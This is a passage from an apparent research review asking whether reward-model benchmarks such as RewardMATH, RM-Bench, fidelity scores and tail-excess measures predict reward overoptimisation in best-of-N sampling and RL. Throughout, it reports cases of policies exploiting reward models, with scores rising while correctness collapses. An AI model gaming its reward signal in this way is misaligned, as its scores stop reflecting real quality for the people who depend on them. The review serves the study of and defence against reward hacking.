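Liu and colleagues also examined style by scoring the policies on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, with and without an adjustment for length and Markdown. Policies did better under the adjustment when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. Adjusting for length alone on a different chat benchmark gave the same result. This is plausible, because a reward model that overvalues formatting should train a policy to use more of it. But each trend rests on four points, and one reward model has a chat Hard accuracy of 52.8% while the other three score between 12.6% and 20.2%. The result shows that a policy can inherit a bias, but it doesn't measure how much the bias reduces true reward,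 because a more elaborate style is not in itself a reduction.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings.

### One right answer against nine wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) starts from another giveaway in RewardBench's maths pairs, besides format. The right answers are human solutions that skip steps, while the wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without preference training and spell out every step. The paper's replacement, RewardMATH, uses a language model to rewrite each human solution step by step, then compares it with nine wrong answers from various models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer above all nine, which would happen 10% of the time by guessing.

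Reward models scored much lower on RewardMATH than on RewardBench, and their ranking changed. *AceMath* (2024), which tested its own reward models on both benchmarks, contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with 1.4 billion parameters, ranked near the top of RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that had come last on RewardBench.

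*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the optimised policies' results, while RewardBench scores hardly correlated at all. When correctness under best-of-N was plotted as N grew, reward models with higher RewardMATH scores showed less collapse, while some that did well on RewardBench deteriorated quickly. Of the evidence linking matched pairs to outcomes, this comes closest to measuring exploitation. However, the trend is a visual one, and a curve can look better because it climbs higher as well as because it falls less.

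### A number for overoptimisation

The same group then tried to express each curve as a single number. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models, nine that score whole answers and five process reward models. For each of 500 maths problems, a policy wrote 1,024 answers. The researchers calculated the true reward of the answer that each reward model would select at different values of N, up to a KL distance of 5.93 nats, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N parabola to the results. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as

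γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL distance and k is its largest value. The curve g is the true reward when the policy is optimised against the reward model, and f is the true reward when it is optimised against the gold standard. Both are zero for the unoptimised policy. The researchers used two gold standards, a strong process reward model and correctness. The figures below use correctness.

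A perfect reward model has a γ of 0, and one that selects no better than a random draw has a flat curve and a γ of 1. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a test that predicts γ from fewer answers would be useful.

Despite its name, γ measures the average shortfall from perfect selection, not exploitation alone. It is much like the regret that Wen and colleagues defined. Suppose that f(x) = x and k = 2, so the area under f is 2. Reward model A produces the curve g(x) = 0.5x, which rises steadily to 1. Reward model B produces g(x) = x(1 − 0.375x), which peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.5. The area between f and g is 1 in both cases, so both models have a γ of 0.5, even though only B lost true reward as optimisation continued.

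In practice, γ gives almost the same information as final performance. The correlation between γ and the share of correct answers under best-of-64, calculated from the published results for one policy, is −0.99. A test that predicts γ therefore in effect predicts which reward models select the most correct answers.

### Sixteen ways to build the test

Kim and colleagues scored the 14 reward models on 16 versions of a maths test, all built from the same 500 problems. The versions differed in the source of the right and wrong answers, the number of each, and how strict the scoring was. The table gives r², the square of the correlation, for nine of them. The first column of results uses answers from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialised in maths, and the second uses answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general policy. The last column is calculated from the published scores of the ten reward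 models that the researchers also used to train the MetaMATH policy with PPO.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | γ, MetaMATH | γ, Llama 3 | Correctness after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One, from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from varied models | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
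| GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Three, from varied models | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine, from varied models | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models (every comparison must be right) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models (share of comparisons right) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

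The top row is modelled on RewardBench's maths pairs and the fifth on RM-Bench. Their r² values in the first column are 0.03 and 0.41, which correspond to correlations of magnitude 0.18 and 0.64. Liu and colleagues reported similar correlations, 0.21 and 0.55, using different reward models and outcome measures.

With 14 reward models, the 95% interval is 0 to about 0.42 for the top row and about 0.52 to 0.94 for one matched answer from varied models. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Two process reward models were far better than the other twelve at selecting correct answers, but leaving them out lowers the 0.82 only to 0.66.

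Using the same problems for the test and for measuring the outcome gives every version of the test some advantage. On 390 problems from China's college entrance exam, which appeared in no version, r² with best-of-64 correctness is 0.67 for the version with one matched answer and 0.05 for the version that imitates RewardBench.

### Why matching helps

Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written ones averaged 407. When the right answer is a short human solution and the wrong answer is a long machine-written one, a reward model's score depends heavily on how it rewards length and presentation. These matter much less in best-of-N, where every candidate comes from the same policy and the styles are similar.

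The OpenAssistant reward model shows how misleading this can be. It scored 95.1% when the right answers were human-written solutions, but only 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote those solutions and the wrong answers stayed the same. Its γ was 0.99, so it selected answers about as well as picking at random.

Five of the 14 reward models scored between 94% and 99% on the unmatched test. Comparing these five is a way to check whether matched pairs can distinguish reward models that the easier, unmatched test can't.

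| Reward model | Unmatched pairs | One matched answer, varied models | γ | Correct under best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 75.1% | 0.60 | 46.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1% | 74.1% | 0.66 | 41.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% | 68.9% | 0.75 | 39.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 67.5% | 0.78 | 37.8% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1% | 50.6% | 0.99 | 26.2% |

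The matched test ranks all five in the same order as their results. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing this, but a pattern picked out after seeing the data deserves less confidence than that figure suggests.

An unmatched maths test with an obvious length difference is a weak baseline. Ordinary preference accuracy on real human votes would be a fairer one, but it doesn't separate these reward models either. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the two InternLM2 models, ArmoRM and an earlier version of the Skywork model all scored between 60.6% and 62.4%. The four models' correctness accuracy on the same benchmark was also similar (60% to 63%), perhaps because that measure covers more than maths.

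RM-Bench itself matches these results better than the imitation of it did. In same-style maths accuracy, InternLM2-7B scores 71.6%, InternLM2-20B 68.2% and the earlier Skywork model 65.9%, again the same order as their results. In Hard maths accuracy, the two InternLM2 models score almost the same, at 67.0% and 67.4%.

### Why near-copies of one answer do not help

Replacing one wrong answer with three made the test more reliable when the three came from varied models (0.92, against 0.82 with one wrong answer). When the three were the same wrong answer written in different styles, the figure fell to 0.21.

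Part of the reason is statistical. If a test averages m comparisons per problem, and the reward model's errors on them have a correlation of ρ with one another, the noise from those comparisons shrinks to

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

of its size for a single comparison. Three unrelated wrong answers (ρ = 0) cut the noise to a third. Three styles of one wrong answer contain the same mistake, so a reward model that misses it in one version will probably miss it in the others. With ρ at 0.8, the noise falls only to 87%.

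Kim and colleagues measured the lack of variety by embedding each answer and calculating how far apart the embeddings were. Wrong answers from different models were nearly five times as far apart as versions of one wrong answer written in three styles.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the three styles did far worse than a single wrong answer from varied models. The result also depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. With the GPT-4o rewrite as the right answer, r² was 0.50 when all the wrong answers came from Gemma 2 27B, 0.68 for Qwen 1.5 7B, 0.70 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.75 for Mixtral 8x7B. A random mixture of models gave 0.82, and repeating the random draw gave the same figure. Each model makes characteristic mistakes, and a test limited to one model's mistakes may miss those the policy makes.

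The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations. No version used three different wrong answers from a single model, or one GPT-4o answer in a single style. The jump from 0.21 to 0.92 therefore coincided with changes in both the source of the answers and the number of distinct mistakes.

Style differences might also have distorted the result, because a reward model that recognises correctness well would score lower if it preferred long, formatted wrong answers to short right ones. To check this, Kim and colleagues rescored their imitation of RM-Bench using only the pairs whose answers had the same style. The r² fell from 0.41 to 0.34, so the pairs with different styles were not weakening the prediction and may have slightly improved it.

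None of the 16 versions used strict minimal pairs, in which someone edits a right answer to make it wrong. The evidence favours pairs that match in length and general presentation but contain many different real mistakes. No one has tested whether single-word edits would do as well as separate attempts.

InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked the right answer above a single wrong one 75.1% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer above all nine wrong ones on only 8% of problems. It did so on 37.3%, so its failures must be concentrated on particular problems, which one comparison per problem can't show. On such a problem, many different wrong answers outscore the right one, and drawing more candidates is unlikely to help.

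### A weaker link to PPO

The benchmark versions that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting correctness after PPO. Scoring answers by whether every comparison was right gave an r² of 0.94 with γ and 0.74 with correctness after PPO. Scoring the same answers by the share of comparisons that were right gave 0.89 and 0.83. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and advise against designing a benchmark only to match γ.

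Their more specific explanation is easier to accept. Best-of-N uses only the top-scoring answer, so one wrong answer that scores higher than every right one spoils the selection. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so a reward model that orders most of them correctly can still help. But the difference is small. The correlations are 0.91 and 0.86 with ten reward models, and a single unusual training run could reverse their order.

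The PPO results vary too little to show much about how well any test predicts them. After training, the MetaMATH policies answered between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems correctly. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so many of the differences between policies could be noise. Under best-of-64, the same ten reward models produced results from 26.2% to 56.2%. PPO had a KL penalty, a very small learning rate and only two passes through the data, so it probably changed the policy too little to exploit the reward models.

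Heavier training could lead to a very different outcome. Tiwari and colleagues examined how the two reward models with the lowest γ, process reward models from Skywork and Qwen, handle corrupted reasoning. They report that a policy trained to maximise scores from such models came to score almost perfectly while getting fewer than 4% of the maths problems right. Excellent results on matched pairs and under best-of-1,024 did not rule out severe exploitation under reinforcement learning.

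### Code and safety

Outside maths, Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models on prompts that each had three right and three wrong answers from varied models, and used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling. For code, scores on this test tracked the share of working programs more closely than scores on RewardBench or RM-Bench did.

For safety, the outcome was how often the selected answer refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with this outcome. Kim and colleagues' own test had a positive rank correlation with it above 0.6, but the r² was not significant. A small language model judged the outcome on 200 prompts, half of them written to be misleading, and Kim and colleagues describe the outcome as unstable.

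The negative result conflicts with the correlation of 0.55 that Liu and colleagues reported, which included safety as one of its three domains. It is only weak evidence against minimal pairs in general, because RM-Bench's safety pairs compare a refusal with a full reply. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on RM-Bench's overall average, a quarter of which comes from safety.

These outcomes are again final performance, since each reward model was measured at a single value of N.

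### Checking the judge's reasons

*R-Align* contains the clearest case of two reward models that were indistinguishable by ordinary accuracy but differed in how far a policy exploited them. Both models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, explain their choices. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward score rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average performance on tests of maths, science, code and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

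A judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the judge correctly chooses the sympathetic reply but gives the bulleted list as its reason. The researchers' *fidelity score* therefore counts a pair only if the judge chooses the labelled answer and its reasons match a reference explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the judge's reasons matched them.

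| Benchmark | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Fidelity, RRM-32B | Fidelity, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 30.6 | 44.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 24.5 | 41.1 |

The judges' label accuracy differs by less than a point on every benchmark, while their fidelity differs by about 14 to 17 points. The policy exploited the judge with the lower fidelity.

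On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the policies' final performance was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for label accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar contrasts (0.924 against 0.382, and 0.963 against 0.220). But the published numbers cover only seven judges. Without RRM-32B, the HelpSteer3 correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy, and six judges are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

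Nearly all of the advantage of minimal-pair scores therefore comes from one exploited reward model. Label accuracy was almost as good for choosing among the reward models that were safe to train against, but it was useless for spotting the unsafe one. A good test of exploitability should produce this pattern, but a single case can't show that it would happen again.

Fidelity uses ordinary pairs, not minimal ones. The researchers did not test whether RRM-32B also fails on crossed-style pairs, such as a pair where the worse reply has the bulleted list.

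### Stability under paraphrase

The remaining evidence comes from robotics and uses content-preserving edits. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied models that watch a robot's attempt at a task and rate its progress from 1 to 5. They kept the recorded attempt the same and reworded the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The benchmark has 2,390 attempts and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models checked the paraphrases for changes in meaning.

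The main measure is the *score crossing rate*, the share of attempts that a model rates as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. When paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the goal, the rate ranged from 9% for a dedicated robot reward model to 61% for one general-purpose model.

To see whether instability affects decisions, Jeung and colleagues had 11 models each choose the best of 20 recorded attempts. Regret, the gap in true progress between the best attempt available and the one chosen, correlated with the score crossing rate at 0.88. The researchers did not train a policy, and the pool of attempts was fixed, so the experiment measured final selection quality at one level of optimisation, not exploitation.

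They also measured ordinary accuracy on pairs of attempts. Its correlation with the same regret, calculated from their published scores, is −0.81. With 11 models, that is too close in strength to the paraphrase measure's 0.88 to say which predicts better. Models that rank attempts accurately also tend to be stable under paraphrase, so the two measures give mostly the same information.

Where pair accuracy and score stability disagree, stability predicts regret better. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked 72.0%, 71.6% and 71.3% of pairs correctly. Their score crossing rates (lower is more stable) were 31%, 30% and 16%, and their regrets were 0.87, 0.82 and 0.58, where a random choice would give 1.40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest pair accuracy of the three but the lowest regret of all 11 models.

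## Does exploitation depend on errors at the top of the score range?

Accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, wherever its answers fall in the score range. But as N grows, the answer users see from best-of-N depends on an ever narrower part of the range at the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how much each part of the range matters and tested whether errors at the top predict when a larger N does harm. Unlike most of the studies so far, theirs measured exploitation directly, as correctness lost while the score rises.

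### How much each part of the range matters

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of a policy's answers at percentile u of the score range. If true reward is correctness, Q(0.99) is the share of answers at the 99th percentile that are right.

The winner's percentile has the density N · u^(N−1) that also gave the KL formula, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The average true reward under best-of-N is therefore

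V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The top 1% of scores supplies 1 − 0.99^N of the selected answers, or about 47% at N = 64.

| N | Selected from the top 10% | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 2% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 512 | 100% | 99% | 40% |

Average accuracy can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. A policy is right half the time, and a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, except for a rare kind of wrong answer that outscores everything else. This kind makes up 1% of all the policy's answers, so the reward model still ranks 98% of right-wrong pairs correctly. Best-of-8 sampling returns a right answer 92% of the time, best-of-64 53%, and best-of-512 less than 1%.

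The effect of one more sample has its own formula:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra sample matters only if it beats the current best, in which case expected true reward changes by the difference in Q between the two. The slope of Q at u has weight u^N (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of going from 64 samples to 65 depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile. More samples can lower expected true reward only if Q falls somewhere, and the location of the fall determines the N at which the loss appears.

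Gui and colleagues also proved that V cannot turn more often than Q does. As described earlier, Khalaf and colleagues concluded that true reward under best-of-N turns at most once. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it can fail when Q turns twice. For example, suppose Q is 0.2 up to the median, 0.7 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.3 up to the 99th and 0.6 above that. V then climbs to 0.54 at N = 4, drops to 0.39 near N = 28 and recovers to almost 0.60 by N = 512. Averaging over easy and hard prompts could produce a curve like this.

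### Four kinds of error

Whether Q falls at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error. A very high score then has two possible explanations: the answer is good, or the error is large. With right answers worth 1 and wrong ones worth 0, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

odds = (share right / share wrong) × p(s − 1) / p(s)

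where p is the probability density of the error. A right answer needs an error of only s − 1 to reach the score, while a wrong one needs an error of s. The table applies this to a policy that is right half the time. In the last row, wrong answers have a wider error curve than right ones, so the two densities come from different curves.

| Error | Right at score 2 | At 3 | At 5 | At 10 | Best-of-N as N grows |
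|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | >99% | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% | Improves, then returns to the average |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for wrong answers | 67% | 45% | 2% | 0% | Can end below random choice |

Under Gaussian error, the extra error a wrong answer needs to reach the same score as a right one becomes less plausible as the score rises. Under Laplace error, it stays equally implausible. Student's t has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, so one more point of error eventually makes hardly any difference to plausibility. The score then carries no information, and the selected answers are no better than average. Gui and colleagues proved the first three outcomes for any bounded true reward. Wen and colleagues'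 noise model, described earlier, never predicted a decline because it used Gaussian error.

The peak comes earlier when the error has heavier tails. In the binary case, correctness peaks at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, N = 11 with three and N = 22 to 24 with five. Better average accuracy delays the loss and makes it smaller. In a simulation with heavy-tailed error and true reward between −1.73 and 1.73, raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. The loss by N = 512 fell from 0.50 to 0.30.

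The last row of the table is the most worrying because true reward falls even without heavy tails. In one simulation with wider errors on bad answers, the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but true reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60. With a correlation of 0.5, true reward peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94, ending lower than with random choice.

A test on a limited number of samples also cannot guarantee safety at a larger N. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, those answers affect at most 0.3% of selections under best-of-32, but 63% under best-of-10,000.

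### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. They pick a very high score t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers add at least about c to the average score, because each scores more than t. When the scores are heavy-tailed, such answers are not very rare under the starting policy, so the KL divergence needed to make them more common shrinks to zero as t grows. A policy can therefore raise its average score by any amount while staying almost identical to the starting policy, with a true reward no higher than before. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

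If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, loosening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar split for a simpler optimiser, closer to best-of-N, that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

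Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They sampled 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling-7B, a publicly available reward model. The scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL distance, and this would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

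Light tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true reward. In their example, true reward follows a normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. Only mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, get a normally distributed random error that averages zero. Nearly every extreme score then belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, so strong selection brings true reward back to the average. This is the same mechanism as in the last row of the table. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors accompany low true reward, and there true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The outcome therefore depends on which answers have the large errors as well as on the weight of the tail.

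### Sixty-five tests on real answers

For real data, Gui and colleagues reused the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which covers five tasks: maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Four language models wrote the answers, and 13 reward models scored them, making 65 combinations of task and reward model.

*Tail excess* is the average true reward in the top part of the score range minus the average over all answers. Here it was the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of each prompt's 32 answers, minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six combinations, all in coding.

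| Reward model | Right-wrong pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

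Only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise and fall. Selecting with Starling, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron did harm from the second sample on. InternLM2-7B had the lowest γ of the five reward models compared earlier on maths, so its good selection there did not carry over to this domain. Kwa and colleagues had thought Starling's scores looked light-tailed, and therefore safe.

To test whether the two measures predict when a limit on N helps, the researchers split each combination's prompts into two halves. They chose the best limit on one half and checked whether it helped on the other. It clearly helped in 9 of the 130 halves, eight in coding and one in science. They scored each measure by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen half where the limit helped had a worse reading than a randomly chosen half where it didn't. The AUC was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for rank accuracy, the share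 of right-wrong pairs ranked correctly. Out of 1,089 possible comparisons, the order was wrong in about 19 for tail excess and 30 for rank accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the difference could be due to chance.

This result supports using rank accuracy to predict these failures, but not ordinary preference benchmarks. The researchers calculated rank accuracy on the same policies' answers to the same kind of prompt, with verified labels. It was near or below 50% in all six failures, so a developer with those labels would already have had a warning. Accuracy on human preferences did not predict the failures. In Frick and colleagues' comparison of nine reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-7B had the third and fourth highest accuracy on human preferences, yet both fail here. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy and does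 not fail.

A separate experiment suggests what tail excess might add to rank accuracy as a predictor of exploitability. A Tulu 3 reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When it received both question and answer, it ranked 74.1% of pairs correctly, and correctness showed no clear decline as N increased. When it received only the answer, formatted as if a user had written it, it ranked 58.1% of pairs correctly. Correctness then peaked at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256, while the excess in the top 1% of scores went from +5.4 points to −3.1. On easier school maths problems, removing the question lowered rank accuracy to 56.9% but caused no clear decline in correctness. Correctness therefore clearly declined in only one of two cases with similar rank accuracy, though the tasks also differed.

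Tail excess depends as much on which policy wrote the answers as on the reward model. On coding problems, Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs and −12.7 when Claude 3 Haiku did. The tail excess also changed sign between policies in the other five failures. A single exploitability rating for a reward model would hide these reversals.

The problem also occurs outside code. *From Curiosity to Caution* used up to 512 samples from a small Llama model, scored by a reward model from OpenAssistant. Correctness fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Pools of 32 answers could not have shown losses that begin only in larger pools.

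Tail excess needs correctness labels, which are expensive outside maths and code. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) avoids labels by estimating the shape of the upper tail from each prompt's scores alone. It selects more cautiously when many scores are close to the maximum, and reports better results than fixed selection rules across maths, multiple-choice and preference tests. But score shape is an unreliable warning for plain best-of-N, because replacing every score s with e^s makes the tail much heavier without changing which response is selected. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself because the data lacked the normalised scores it requires.

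### The same weighting in reinforcement learning

Gui and colleagues studied only best-of-N, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived a similar formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They assume that the score depends only on true reward, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that training reaches the exact optimum. With β for the strength of the penalty, the average true reward is

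∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential takes the place of N · u^(N−1). At the KL distance usually quoted for best-of-64, about 3.17 nats, 1/β is about 65, and 48% of the policy's answers come from the top 1% of scores, almost the same as under best-of-64. Real training stops short of the optimum, so this is only a guide.

The size of the errors matters as well as their location. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers but ranks the rest correctly. If it reverses the best tenth, it still ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, because it errs only when both answers fall in that tenth. Heavy optimisation then leads to answers at the 90th percentile, a modest loss. The earlier example, in which wrong answers reached the top, was far more damaging at a similar accuracy.

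Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by finding differences between two answers. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most diverse set from several strong models. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO against each type of rubric. The table shows each rubric type's agreement with GPT-4.1's choices between answers from the base model and between answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. It also shows the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

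| Rubric refined with | Accuracy, weaker answers | Accuracy, stronger answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

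Ties count as errors, so accuracies below 50% aren't necessarily worse than guessing. The second and third rows are the most informative. The good pair gave slightly higher accuracy on weak answers, but the great pair gave higher accuracy on strong answers and a better policy. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that test pairs of a top answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results.

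Win rates measure final quality, but the researchers also trained for longer on health and finance prompts. With the initial rubrics, or those refined on a single pair, win rates and scores on professional benchmarks peaked early and then fell quickly. With the rubrics refined on great and diverse pairs, the decline came much later. This is evidence about exploitation, although these rubrics had also gone through more rounds of refinement.

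### Which minimal pairs would matter

Neither Gui and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested minimal pairs, but their results imply that how useful a minimal pair is depends on whether its wrong answer resembles the wrong answers that score highest. In the six coding failures, the wrong programs among the top four scores were longer than other wrong programs, by about 13% and about three lines. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text around the code and 13 points less likely to include examples or checks. These averages don't show what caused the high scores, but they suggest that a test built from short or visibly broken programs would miss the kinds of errors that scored highest.

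A small edit to a high-scoring answer usually leaves the score high, so the resulting pair tests the score range that best-of-64 selects from, provided that the policy makes the kind of mistake the edit introduces. The same edit to a mediocre answer tests a lower range, which best-of-64 almost never selects from.

If a reward model gives right and wrong versions of an answer the same score, selecting by score leaves their proportions unchanged, so extra samples don't improve correctness. Correctness falls only if wrong answers become more common as the score rises. Accuracy near 50% on minimal pairs made from top-scoring answers therefore suggests that correctness will stop improving as more samples are drawn, and accuracy well below 50% suggests that it will fall.

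The exception is a reward model that favours length and cannot detect slips, used with a policy that makes more slips in long answers. The reward model would score 50% on same-style pairs, but selecting answers by its reward would increase the number of slips.

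## Does training on near-identical wrong answers make a reward model harder to exploit?

Reward models that rank matched pairs well tend to select better answers, but this may be only because stronger reward models do better at both. If spotting small mistakes protects against exploitation, training a reward model to spot more of them should reduce the true reward that a policy loses under optimisation. Since 2024, several groups have trained reward models on edited or specially chosen wrong answers. Most reported benchmark scores, some compared the answers that the new reward models selected, and two tracked answer quality while a policy trained against them.

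### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a wrong answer that a model finds difficult to tell from a right one. Developers of search engines and image classifiers collected such examples long before anyone did so for reward models. Take a program that learns to match questions with passages. For each question it scores one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, and training minimises a *contrastive* loss,

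−log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(sⱼ)) )

where s⁺ is the relevant passage's score and the sⱼ are the scores of the others. Training pushes down each irrelevant passage in proportion to its share of the denominator. Suppose the relevant passage scores 2, one near miss scores 1.5, and nine passages on unrelated subjects score −3. The near miss gets a push of 0.36 and each unrelated passage gets 0.004. Almost all the learning comes from the near miss, so developers search their collections for irrelevant passages with high scores and train on those. This search is called *hard-negative mining*.

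With only one irrelevant passage, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, so reward models also learn most from hard negatives.

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early use of the idea. When the developers found a policy exploiting the reward model during PPO, they added comparisons that targeted that exploit. Editing a right answer to make it wrong produces hard negatives without waiting for a policy to find them.

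### What a minimal pair cannot teach

The invented reward model with the score c + 0.4s shows what to expect from such edits. Let training adjust both weights, so that the score is a·c + b·s. If m is the right answer's lead and η the size of a training step, one Bradley-Terry step changes the weights by

change in a = η · σ(−m) · (difference in c)

change in b = η · σ(−m) · (difference in s)

| Training pair | Weight on correctness (a) | Weight on style (b) |
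|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answer in the same style | Rises | Stays the same |
| Plain right answer, stylish wrong answer | Rises | Falls |
| Two equally good answers in different styles, labelled as a tie | Stays the same | Moves towards zero |

Training on same-style pairs leaves b at 0.4 however long it continues, because both answers in a pair have the same s. It still helps by raising a, since a wrong answer must lead by more than a/b steps of style to outscore a correct one. Raising a from 1 to 3 raises that threshold from 2.5 steps to 7.5. A policy that can add eight steps of style still exploits the reward model.

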